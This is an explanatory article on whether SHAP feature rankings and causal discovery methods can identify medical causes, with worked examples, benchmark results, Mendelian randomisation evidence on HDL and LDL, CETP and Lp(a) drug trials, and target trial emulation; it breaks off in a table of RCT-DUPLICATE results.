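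Relaxing the written criteria may also do less than expected to make trials representative. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites the small effect of lung cancer criteria on hazard ratios and suggests that doctors tend to recruit patients with a better prognosis regardless of the criteria.

Before relying on such an analysis, a team should check that its emulation reproduces the original trial's result. It can then estimate the effect for the exact set of criteria it plans to use, preferably in patients whose records were not used to choose those criteria. The team should check safety separately, because a treatment can have the same hazard ratio in frail patients as in others and still cause more side effects in the frail patients. The broader trial is the final test, provided it enrols enough of the newly eligible patients.

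### Subgroups

Researchers also use SHAP to look for patients who would benefit most from a treatment. This requires a model of the treatment's effect rather than a model of the outcome. Suppose a cancer drug adds six months of life for patients with a certain mutation and nothing for others, while each decade of age shortens survival by a year with or without the drug. Age is prognostic (it predicts the outcome), and the mutation is predictive (the drug's effect varies with it). A SHAP ranking for a survival model might well put age first, although age is irrelevant to who should get the drug.

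Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues (2025), in *Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers*, apply SHAP to the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ]

Here Y(1) is the outcome a patient would have with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, and the average is over patients with characteristics x. Both outcomes are never observed for the same patient, so τ(x) must be estimated with a model. The simplest approach fits one model to the treated patients and another to the untreated, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. Several other approaches involve more steps, so Svensson and colleagues add a step that works with all of them. They train a boosted tree model to predict the estimated effects from the patients' characteristics, and compute SHAP values for that model.

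This targets the right quantity, but errors in the first step carry over to the scores. If the two survival models in the cancer example estimated that an extra decade of age shortens survival by 11 months with the drug and 13 months without it, subtracting their predictions would make the drug appear to work better in older people, and age would get a SHAP value as though it were predictive. Svensson and colleagues warn that choosing patients by a marker that is only prognostic is likely to overstate the benefit for some of them.

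*ConfoundingSHAP* adds that these scores do not identify confounders either. A variable that changes the outcome equally with and without treatment cancels out when one outcome is subtracted from the other, even if it strongly affects who gets treated. *Causal machine learning reveals age-dependent radiation dose effects on mandibular osteoradionecrosis* (2026), about damage to the jawbone after radiotherapy, reports two separate scores for each clinical factor. It uses SHAP to measure the factor's correlation with the outcome, and counts how many times a causal forest splits on the factor to measure its contribution to differences in the treatment effect.

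Svensson and colleagues concentrate on randomised trials, where confounding of the treatment is not a concern. But randomising the treatment does not randomise the features that modify its effect. Suppose that a drug improves a symptom score by 4 points in patients with healthy kidneys and does nothing for the rest. The trial does not record kidney function, but it does record a blood marker. Of the patients with a high marker, 80% have healthy kidneys, compared with 20% of those with a low marker. The average effects are

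- high marker: 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 points
- low marker: 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 points

Both figures are valid causal effects of the drug, because it was randomly assigned within each group. The marker would rightly come first in a SHAP ranking of the treatment effect, and doctors could use it to decide whom to treat. But the marker itself was not randomly assigned, so the two groups also differ in kidney function. A supplement that raised the marker would not make the drug work better. The marker would also stop being a useful guide in a hospital where it was unrelated to kidney function.

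A team that only wants to use the marker to select patients can test it in a new trial that enrols people with high and low values. Such a trial has to be large, because with two groups of equal size, detecting a difference between their treatment effects takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A team that wants to change the marker has to randomise both the drug and the marker. The blood pressure trial after cardiac arrest had this kind of design, since it also randomly assigned each patient to one of two oxygen targets.

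## Causal discovery as a check

A team needs to know which variables cause which to choose adjustment variables or interpret a subgroup, and a SHAP ranking does not contain that information. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer it from data. They examine how all the variables, including the outcome, relate to one another and look for the causal graphs that could have produced those relations.

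Causal discovery relies mainly on conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among people with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help guess the other. Different causal graphs can imply different conditional independences, so data can rule some graphs out.

### The PC algorithm, step by step

The best-known algorithm is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose, as an invented example, that insulin has come top of a SHAP ranking for kidney disease, as it did in the simulation by Carriero and colleagues. The team collects new records of insulin dose, severity of diabetes, kidney damage and inherited risk of kidney disease. Unknown to the team, the true graph is

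insulin ← diabetes → kidney damage ← inherited risk

With enough data, PC proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, which makes six lines.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. Inherited risk is unrelated to diabetes and to insulin, so two lines go.
3. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent given a third. Among patients with equally severe diabetes, insulin dose is unrelated to kidney damage, so that line goes too. With more variables, PC would also hold two or more of them fixed at once.
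4. Look for colliders. Diabetes and inherited risk both have a line to kidney damage but none to each other, and they were independent without holding kidney damage fixed. This is possible only if both arrows point into kidney damage.
5. Add any arrow whose reversal would create a loop or a collider that step 4 did not find. Here there are none to add.

The result is

insulin — diabetes → kidney damage ← inherited risk

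PC has removed the direct link between the suspect and the outcome. But it cannot orient the line between insulin and diabetes, because two graphs fit the data equally well:

- insulin ← diabetes → kidney damage
- insulin → diabetes → kidney damage

In both graphs, insulin and kidney damage are related overall and independent given diabetes. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the graphs, which give different answers to the team's question. Suppose every variable has variance 1, insulin and diabetes have a correlation of 0.8, and each unit of diabetes severity adds 0.5 units of kidney damage. Insulin then has no effect on kidney damage in the first graph and an effect of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the second. Doctors prescribe insulin because of diabetes, so medical knowledge is enough to choose the first graph here, but there may be no such knowledge for an unfamiliar protein.

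PC can do better when the suspect is an effect of the outcome. Suppose the suspect is not insulin but a blood marker that rises when the kidneys are damaged. The marker is related to diabetes and to inherited risk, but independent of both given kidney damage, so it keeps only its line to kidney damage. Step 4 again finds the collider. Step 5 then adds the arrow kidney damage → marker, because the reverse arrow would create further colliders that step 4 did not find. The small simulated systems of Flaxman and colleagues showed that a SHAP ranking could not have revealed this.

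### What PC assumes

Matthay, Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Causal Research in Epidemiology*, list four assumptions behind PC:

- **Causal Markov condition:** given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect.
- **Acyclicity:** no variable affects itself through a loop.
- **Causal sufficiency:** the data include every common cause of the recorded variables.
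- **Faithfulness:** every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, and not from effects that happen to cancel out. This has nothing to do with explanation fidelity, which some authors also call faithfulness.

Causal sufficiency is the hardest to defend in hospital data. Suppose the new records had again left out diabetes. PC would then have three variables. Insulin and inherited risk are independent, and both are related to kidney damage, so PC would return

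insulin → kidney damage ← inherited risk

A causal discovery algorithm that assumes all common causes were measured can draw an arrow from a harmless drug to a disease when one of those causes is missing from the data. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, note that healthcare data often violate this assumption, for example when treatment depends on clinical judgement that nobody recorded.

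A failure of faithfulness can hide a real effect. In the earlier dose example, a helpful drug had a weight of exactly 0 in the best predictor when the records included a mediocre severity score. Because the variables were normally distributed, that zero weight means dose and symptoms were independent given the score. PC would therefore remove the line between them and miss the drug's effect.

Exact cancellation is rare, but PC also tests for independence using limited data, and it treats a failure to detect a relation as evidence that there is none. Suppose a real effect leaves a partial correlation of 0.05 between a treatment and an outcome. With 1,000 patients and the usual 5% threshold, the test would miss the effect about 65% of the time, and PC would then delete the line between them. Reducing the miss rate to 20% would take about 3,100 patients. A wrong deletion can also cause errors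 in the later steps, which use the remaining lines to decide where the arrows point.

### FCI and other approaches

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) drops the assumption of causal sufficiency. It starts much as PC does but marks the end of a line with a circle when the data leave that end undetermined. For the records without diabetes, it returns

insulin o→ kidney damage ←o inherited risk

The arrowhead means that kidney damage does not cause insulin use. The circle means that insulin use may cause kidney damage, the two may share a hidden cause, or both. This is correct but does not answer the team's question. FCI still identifies the blood marker as an effect of kidney damage, so that conclusion holds without causal sufficiency. Like PC, however, FCI relies on faithfulness and accurate tests, and it would also miss the drug in the dose example.

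Score-based methods compare whole graphs by score instead of testing independences one at a time. GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) adds and removes arrows to find the graph with the best score. Its score rewards fit and penalises extra arrows. GIES is a version of GES that can also use data from experiments. With observational data alone, graphs that imply the same independences usually get the same score, so the ambiguity about insulin and diabetes remains.

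Functional methods resolve some of this ambiguity by making stronger assumptions about how causes act. LiNGAM assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed. Suppose that X and N are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, and that Y = X + N. Predicting Y from X leaves an error of N, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, and its error depends on Y. The error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Since the error is independent of the predictor only in the true direction, LiNGAM would choose X → Y. If X and N were normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and LiNGAM could not identify the true one.

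Two newer families of causal discovery methods are continuous optimisation and pretrained neural networks. Continuous optimisation methods, such as NOTEARS, gradually adjust a table of arrow strengths while penalising loops. Pretrained networks, such as FADO, learn from many simulated systems.

### Results on known graphs

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems: 1,000 abstract ones, 100 that imitated processes such as healthcare delivery, and 100 that used scientific formulas. In the main test, each method had 1,000 observations per system. The F1 score combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method finds, and a perfect graph scores 1. The control was a simple regression method that puts the variables in random order.

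| Method | Approach | F1, abstract systems | F1, imitated processes | F1, scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Regression in random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC | Independence tests | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM | Functional | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| NOTEARS | Continuous optimisation | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| GIES | Score-based | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | Pretrained network | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

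PC's F1 score was barely higher than the control's, but F1 somewhat understates PC's value, because the control's graph had many false arrows. On the imitated processes, turning the control's graph into the true one would take about 93 corrections, compared with about 34 for PC's. Even so, a team that took an arrow from PC as confirmation of its hypothesis would often be wrong. More data would help only up to a point. In a separate test on systems of 30 variables, most of the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 observations, and the scores levelled off beyond 2,000.

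The ranking of methods changed on 13 real datasets with published graphs. FoundCause, the best method in the simulations, fell to an F1 of 0.21, and another pretrained network, CDFM, led with 0.39. *TabCausal* (2026), which introduces a rival pretrained network, reports 0.18 for PC on the same datasets. These scores are less certain than the scores from simulations because nobody has independently verified the published graphs.

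A method's rank also depends on the kind of simulation. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) simulated brain scans in which the volumes of certain regions affected one another. When the true graph was a chain, 91% of the arrows PC reported and 83% of those GES reported were false. NOTEARS, which did poorly in CausalArena, made only one error.

### Gene experiments

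Cell biology offers a harder test with real interventions. Researchers can use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt one gene at a time and measure how the activity of the others changes. These experiments also allow a comparison with feature rankings, such as those from the popular program GRNBoost. *PSGRN*, a paper on a newer method, explains that GRNBoost predicts each gene's activity from that of all the others and ranks the likely regulators by feature importance.

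The first large benchmark of this kind, *CausalBench* (2022), found that methods designed to use interventions did no better than methods that ignored them, and that causal methods did no better than non-causal ones. *The CausalBench challenge* (2023) reports that a later public contest produced methods that clearly improved with more interventional data. Mesinovic and colleagues point out that the successful designs avoided common assumptions such as acyclicity and causal sufficiency.

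Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested six methods on simulated and real cells. They scored the methods with a variant of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false arrows. In simulations of 10 genes without measurement noise, causal discovery did much better than feature ranking. Two neural causal methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90, and GIES scored 0.76. GRNBoost2, the feature-ranking method, scored 0.53, partly because it often reversed the arrows.

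The advantage did not carry over to real melanoma cells. Mean Difference, which only compares each gene's average activity in cells with and without a given disruption, usually scored best there. AVICI and GRNBoost2 typically came next, while GIES and DCDI often scored close to random. On the full set of 221 genes, no two methods agreed on more than 4.8% of the arrows that either reported.

The true network in these cells is unknown, so Sprengel and Velten scored each graph by how well it matched the changes that followed each disruption. This scoring favours Mean Difference, which measures those same changes and cannot distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. But the large disagreements among the methods can't be due to the scoring. Causal discovery is even harder with hospital records in one respect, because nobody has intervened on the variables one at a time.

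The evidence from clinical data is less direct. Mesinovic and colleagues describe a study of 16 prediction tasks in healthcare, employment, education and social policy, in which causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or selected variables that were no more useful than those chosen by experts. The study measured how well predictions held up in new settings, so it does not show how many of the selected variables were causes.

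### Building a graph into the attribution

Some researchers combine the two approaches and calculate Shapley values that take a causal graph into account. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the payoff as

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here the do-operator changes the person's real features, so the other features respond according to the graph, whereas in interventional SHAP it changes only the model's inputs. Frye, Rowat and Feige's asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional expectation from ordinary SHAP but average only over feature orderings that put causes before their effects, according to the graph.

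Heskes and colleagues use a model with two correlated features that ignores the first of them. A medical version might predict poor sleep from inactivity x₁ and depression x₂ as f(x) = 2x₂. Both features have an average of 0, and the expected depression score of someone with inactivity x₁ is 0.5x₁. Take a patient with a score of 2 on both. If inactivity causes depression, setting inactivity to 2 raises expected depression to 1 and the expected prediction to 2. The causal Shapley value of inactivity is then

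½(2 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 1

If depression causes inactivity instead, making someone inactive does nothing to their depression, and the value is 0.

| Assumed graph | Causal Shapley value of inactivity | Asymmetric Shapley value of inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Inactivity → depression | 1 | 2 |
| Depression → inactivity | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden cause of both | 0 | 1 |
| Each affects the other | 1 | 1 |

The data on the two features are the same in all four rows, so an analyst who had chosen the wrong row could not tell from them. In every row, ordinary SHAP gives 0 in its marginal version and 1 in its conditional version. Heskes and colleagues show a further weakness of asymmetric values, which can change when someone adds an arrow of zero strength. Suppose a model predicts 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, and 0 otherwise. When the prediction is 1, each feature normally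 gets a score of ¼. If the analyst assumes that the first feature precedes the second, the scores become 0 and ½, although neither feature affects the other.

An analyst who is unsure of the causal graph can repeat the calculation with several graphs. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by Bucur, who co-authored the causal version of Shapley values, cites a study of Covid-19 and socioeconomic conditions that considered three plausible partial graphs.

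Even with the correct graph, these scores don't measure effects on the patient, because they still explain the model's prediction. In the dose example with severity unrecorded, the causal Shapley value for a dose of 2 is +1, the same misleading score as in ordinary SHAP. Like cc-Shapley, these methods need someone to supply the graph.

### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, obtain the graph from the data. Their method has four steps:

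1. Run PC on the features and the outcome.
2. Estimate each feature's total effect on the outcome with IDA, an algorithm that considers every graph PC left open. For insulin in the first example, IDA would return both possible effects, 0 and 0.4. Causal SHAP uses average arrow strengths, multiplies them along each path to the outcome, and adds up the paths.
3. Calculate Shapley values with the missing features drawn from the graph, and multiply each value by the feature's share of the total of all the estimated effects, ignoring their signs.
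4. Rescale the scores so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

In one test with 1,000 simulated people, smoking and stress both raised the risk of lung cancer and led people to drink more coffee, which had no effect on the risk. For the person whose scores the paper reports, an ordinary version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, while Causal SHAP correctly gave it 0. In a second simulation, Causal SHAP gave 0 to a mental health score that did not affect heart disease. It also gave sleep and diet, which acted through body mass index, more credit than ordinary SHAP did.

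These simulations suit the method well because the relationships were linear, the data included all common causes, and PC recovered the correct graph. Ng, Wang and colleagues state that they assume no hidden variables, and name FCI as a future way to handle them.

The Causal SHAP paper then applied the method to real data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, where nobody knows the true causal graph. It added features to a random forest in each method's order of importance and measured how well the model predicted. Causal SHAP had the highest AUROC on both datasets, but its lead over the next best method was 0.0005 on one and 0.0008 on the other, while results varied by about 0.02 between runs. A larger lead would not have shown that the ranking was more causal, because a marker of the disease can improve predictions as much as a cause can.

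Errors in the graph carry over into the scores. If PC misses the only path from a real cause to the outcome, Causal SHAP gives that cause a score of exactly 0, and the rescaling shifts its credit to other features. If the records omit diabetes, PC draws the arrow from insulin to kidney damage, and insulin keeps its credit, which is now labeled "causal". In the dose example, the rescaling in step 4 sets the only feature's score to +1, whatever the graph.

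### Causal-washing

Mesinovic and colleagues use the term "causal-washing" for methods described in causal language without the evidence that causal claims require. In their account, some papers refer to causal discovery or causal representations but only measure associations. Others support a causal claim with predictive performance alone, or omit the assumptions on which the claim depends. The test of Causal SHAP on real data also relies on predictive performance alone, though the paper's simulations compare scores with known effects and the paper discloses its main assumption.

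Mesinovic and colleagues propose three tiers to make such claims easier to judge. In the first tier, methods use causal ideas in their design, but researchers make no causal claims. In the second, researchers use methods that learn a causal structure or estimate effects, and check that the results agree with existing knowledge. The third tier is for claims to have discovered a new cause. It requires a plausible mechanism, replication in at least two independent groups of patients, an experiment or prospective intervention study, and an analysis of how sensitive the result is to violated assumptions. A SHAP ranking followed by PC on the same records meets none of these requirements by itself.

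### Two methods, one dataset

A feature's high SHAP ranking and its arrow to the outcome in PC's graph are not independent evidence if both come from the same records, because they share the same chance patterns and omissions. A team can deal with the chance patterns by training the model on half the patients and running PC on the other half, but this doesn't help if a variable such as diabetes is missing from both halves.

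Adding more methods doesn't solve the problem either. Gupta and De (2026), in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis*, combine eleven methods, including SHAP, regression and a causal discovery algorithm, into one score for each possible cause. If the methods' scores vary equally, with variance σ², and have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the average of K methods has a variance of

(σ²/K) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

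With K = 11 and the correlation of about 0.13 that Gupta and De measured, this is about a fifth of the variance of a single method. In their main simulation, an average of 96% of the ten highest-scoring pairs of a driver and an outcome were real. But they acknowledge that a hidden confounder can mislead every method at once, and they present their score as a way to prioritise hypotheses, not to identify causes.

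A more independent check needs information that the first analysis lacked. The team could measure diabetes severity in new patients, or use dates to establish which of two changes came first. It could also study hospitals with different prescribing rules. Matthay and colleagues note that time order and experimental data can each narrow the set of causal graphs that fit.

### Validating a hypothesis or pruning a list

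*Embarrassingly Causal* (2026) is sceptical of causal discovery. It argues that unless subject knowledge already makes the direction of causation clear, several quite different graphs will fit the same data, and any choice of arrows rests on strong extra assumptions. On this view, an estimate from such a graph should not count against a plausible rival explanation for which nobody yet has data. The insulin example supports this argument, since a missing variable produced a wrong arrow that nothing in the remaining data exposed.

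Matthay and colleagues are more optimistic. They think these algorithms can help investigators draw up a causal graph at the start of a study, and they expect the investigators to review and refine what the algorithm proposes. This seems reasonable. A list of rival graphs is more helpful than a ranking for designing a study, because it shows which arrow is in doubt and which measurement might settle it. In the blood marker example, a team that learns its top-ranked marker is probably an effect of the disease has a good reason not to spend money on a trial of a drug that lowers the marker.

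The evidence supports using causal discovery to prune and refine a list of hypotheses, but not to validate a hypothesis. An arrow from a suspected cause to an outcome is only as credible as the assumption that no important variable is missing, and PC performs poorly on known graphs even when that assumption holds. Pruning can also remove a real cause whose effect is weak or happens to be cancelled out. A team that already has good outside evidence for a treatment should therefore not abandon it just because PC deleted a line from the graph.

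## Emulated trials, genetics and randomised trials before clinical action

Cardiologists have already tested one strong predictor, HDL cholesterol, in large randomised trials. HDL cholesterol is the cholesterol that high-density lipoprotein particles carry in the blood, and people with more of this "good" cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Epidemiologists found this association with ordinary statistics, not a black-box model, decades before SHAP existed. But a team with a top-ranked feature faces the same question of whether changing the predictor would help anyone.

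### A strong predictor

*CANHEART*, a commentary on HDL and heart disease, reports that in observational studies the odds of a heart attack are 38% lower in people whose HDL is one standard deviation higher (an odds ratio of 0.62). For LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, the odds ratio is 1.54. A researcher with only these two figures might well have chosen HDL as the better drug target.

Confounding was an obvious worry. *Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* points out that low HDL tends to occur with other traits of metabolic syndrome, such as obesity and high blood sugar. Adjusting for those traits helps only to the extent that they are measured well.

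### Genes as a natural experiment

Mendelian randomisation gets around this problem by comparing people who inherited different versions of a gene. Each parent passes on one of two copies of a gene, more or less at random. If one version raises HDL, the people who inherited it have had higher HDL all their lives, for a reason unrelated to their diet or income. The gene variant is an instrument, like the doctors' prescribing habits in the dose example, and the calculation is the same:

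effect of trait on disease = (effect of variant on disease) / (effect of variant on trait)

For odds ratios, both effects on disease are logarithms. The method relies on three assumptions:

1. The variant really does change the trait.
2. The variant and the disease have no common cause. Ancestry can violate this, if a variant is more common in a population that has more heart disease for other reasons.
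3. The variant affects the disease only through the trait.

Researchers can check the first assumption directly, but the other two need biological arguments and indirect tests. The third often fails because many genes affect several traits (pleiotropy). Suppose a variant raises HDL by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers LDL by 0.1, and that HDL has no effect on heart attacks. If the odds ratio for LDL is 2.13 per standard deviation, the variant changes the log odds of a heart attack by −0.1 × ln 2.13 = −0.076. An analyst who attributes this whole change to HDL will calculate an effect of −0.076/0.2 = −0.38 per standard deviation, an odds ratio of 0.68, and wrongly conclude that raising HDL by one standard deviation lowers the odds of a heart attack by almost a third.

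*High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* describes how Voight and colleagues applied the method to HDL in 2012. They first studied a single variant in LIPG, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL, in 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not. The variant raises HDL by roughly 0.29 standard deviations. If the observational association were causal, carriers' odds ratio for heart attack would have been about 0.62^0.29 = 0.87. It was actually 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.11. They then combined 14 common variants into a score and again found no significant benefit.

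| One standard deviation higher | Odds ratio in observational studies | Odds ratio from the genetic score |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

The genetic results supported LDL as a cause and cast doubt on HDL, but they did not settle the matter. *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions* (Burgess, Freitag and colleagues, 2014) used 185 variants to estimate the effects of HDL, LDL and triglycerides together, which is one way to handle variants that change several of them at once. Its results suggest that HDL may be protective after all.

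The LIPG result has changed too. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* reanalysed the same variant with 122,733 cases of coronary artery disease and 424,528 controls, and found an odds ratio of 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95). The earlier study's interval also contained 0.90, so the two results are consistent, and one of the best-known null results in the field was partly due to sample size. But *Genetic evidence for independent causal relationships between metabolic biomarkers and risk* explains that variants in two other genes, LCAT and LIPC, raise HDL and are associated with a higher risk of coronary disease. The most natural reading is that the effect depends on how a gene raises HDL. If so, raising HDL has no single effect on risk, and a drug developer has to ask about a particular way of raising it.

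### The drugs that raised HDL

Several companies developed drugs that greatly raise HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between lipoprotein particles. Four reached large placebo-controlled trials, listed here in the order of the rows below: ILLUMINATE, dal-OUTCOMES, ACCELERATE and REVEAL.

| Drug | Participants | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Cardiovascular events relative to placebo |
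|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31% to +40% | Very little | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 0.91 |

Pfizer stopped torcetrapib in 2006 because more people were dying on it than on placebo. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib did not differ significantly from placebo. Extended-release niacin, which raises HDL by another route, also failed in large trials. The torcetrapib result is the weakest evidence against HDL itself being protective, because the drug also raised blood pressure, which the later drugs largely avoided.

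Anacetrapib is the exception, and the likely explanation is that it lowered LDL. Kausik Ray, who has led several trials of cholesterol drugs, gives a rule of thumb in an interview with Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials*: lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL reduces cardiovascular events by 22%. Anacetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol, most of which is LDL, by 17 mg/dL. The rule therefore predicts a relative rate of

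0.78^(17/38) ≈ 0.89

which is close to the 0.91 that the trial found. Nothing is left over for the doubling of HDL to explain. The same rule does less well for evacetrapib, which lowered LDL by more and had no benefit. That trial stopped after about two years, compared with about four for anacetrapib, and the benefit of lower LDL builds up over time, so the LDL explanation is plausible but not airtight. The trials cannot settle it, since each randomised a drug that changed HDL and LDL together. Randomisation establishes what the drug did to patients, and leaves open which of its effects was responsible.

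Merck decided not to seek approval for anacetrapib, and European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure* describes how the drug class nearly disappeared. The class has now returned with a different purpose. In July 2026, the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026) recommended a new CETP blocker, obicetrapib, for lowering LDL. The opinion does not mention raising HDL as a benefit.

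Nobody yet knows whether obicetrapib prevents heart attacks. Its outcomes trial, PREVAIL, has more than 9,500 patients, and NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), the developer, expects an interim result in early 2027. The company also reports 23% fewer major cardiovascular events in two earlier trials combined. It reports a mediation analysis that attributes 84.5% of this reduction to lower LDL and lower lipoprotein(a), mainly lower LDL. That percentage deserves some caution because the trials randomised the drug, not the LDL level each patient reached, so the analysis needs the usual assumptions about confounding between LDL and heart disease.

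### A genetically supported drug that failed

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle resembling LDL whose level depends mostly on genes. The genetic evidence for Lp(a) was strong, unlike that for HDL. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (November 2026) reported that the drug pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% in more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease. The drug made no difference to how soon they had a heart attack, a stroke, an urgent procedure to open an artery, or a cardiovascular death.

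Ray still considers Lp(a) a cause of heart disease. On this view, the trial tests whether lowering it helps people who already have the disease and take other treatments. Ray suggests that such patients may benefit only if they start with higher levels or are treated for longer, or that the drug might work better before the disease develops. These possibilities are reasonable, but they were proposed after the result and need their own trials. They also point to a general limit of Mendelian randomisation. A gene variant acts from birth, while a trial gives a drug to people in their sixties for a few years, so the two methods can produce different results even when both are correct.

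Both kinds of evidence are stronger for LDL. 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reports that another LDL-lowering drug, inclisiran, reduced cardiovascular events when added to standard treatment.

| Predictor | Genetic evidence | Trials of drugs that change it |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | Mixed, depends on the gene | No benefit that lower LDL does not explain |
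| Lp(a) | Strong | No benefit in the first large trial, in people who already had heart disease |
| LDL | Strong | Benefit with several types of drug |

A ranking by predictive importance would not have put these three in the right order. Genetics did better, but not perfectly. Across medicine as a whole, *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a drug whose mechanism has genetic support is 2.6 times as likely to get from its first clinical trial to approval as one without it. If 8 in 100 unsupported drugs succeed, about 21 in 100 supported ones would, so most would still fail. The estimate is also based on drugs that companies chose to develop, and they may have chosen the supported ones partly because those diseases were already better understood.

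Many features in a clinical model have no useful genetic instrument. A genetic variant can stand in for lifelong, slightly higher blood pressure, but not for a treatment decision such as starting noradrenaline in the first hour after a cardiac arrest. For treatment decisions, the nearest observational substitute for a randomised trial is usually an emulated trial.

### Specifying the trial first

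In target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, and then copy it as closely as they can with existing records. Trial Pathfinder did this for lung cancer. The lead about insulin and kidney disease could go through the same process:

| Element | Trial the team would like to run | Emulation in hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with type 2 diabetes who need another drug, have never used insulin and have working kidneys | The same, judged only from records made before treatment starts |
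| Treatment strategies | Start insulin, or start a specified alternative | A first prescription for one or the other |
| Assignment | Random | By the doctor, so the team adjusts for severity of diabetes and other reasons for the choice |
| Time zero | The day of randomisation | The day of the first prescription |
| Outcome | Kidney failure within five years | The same, from diagnoses and dialysis records |
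| Estimand | Difference in five-year risk between the two strategies | The same difference, after adjustment |

The estimand is the exact quantity the study is meant to estimate. "The effect of insulin" is too vague, because starting insulin and staying on it for five years are different strategies and may have different effects. A SHAP value for insulin does not specify an alternative treatment, a starting day or a period of follow-up, so a team that fills in this table will often find that its lead could mean several things.

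Time zero is the day on which a patient meets the eligibility criteria, enters one of the treatment groups and starts to count towards the results. In a trial, these things happen together. In records, they can easily come apart. Suppose that 1,000 people are diagnosed with a disease and 200 die within six months. At six months, doctors give half of the 800 survivors a drug that does nothing, and over the next six months 10% of each half die. If the analyst counts from diagnosis and sorts people by whether they ever took the drug, the results are

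- drug: 40 deaths in 400 people, or 10%
- no drug: 200 + 40 = 240 deaths in 600 people, or 40%.

The useless drug seems to prevent three quarters of deaths because everyone who took it had to survive for six months first, a period epidemiologists call immortal time. Starting follow-up at six months for both groups gives the correct death rate of 10% in each. Adjusting for age or severity is unnecessary and might not correct the error.

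Emulation does not solve the problem of confounders that nobody recorded, whether the team adjusts by matching or by double machine learning.

Of 200 studies that set out to emulate a target trial, 85 did not describe every key part of the emulation. Under the TARGET statement, a 2025 reporting guideline with a 21-item checklist, researchers should state the protocol of the target trial, explain how they matched each part of it to their data, and report the assumptions behind the estimate. Complete reporting makes confounding easier to recognise but does not remove it.

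### How often emulations match real trials

The largest test of such methods is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project with funding from the US Food and Drug Administration. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) covers 32 trials of medicines for conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and lung disease. The team copied each trial's design using American insurance claims, matched patients who started one drug with similar patients who started the other, and tried to balance more than 100 characteristics. The team registered every protocol before looking at how treatment related to outcomes.

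The correlation between the trial results and the emulations was 0.82. In about two thirds of the pairs, the emulated estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. These six show how much the adjustment could achieve, and where it fell short:

| Trial (condition) | Randomised result | Emulation before adjustment | Emulation after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
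| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ONTARGET (cardiovascular risk) | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

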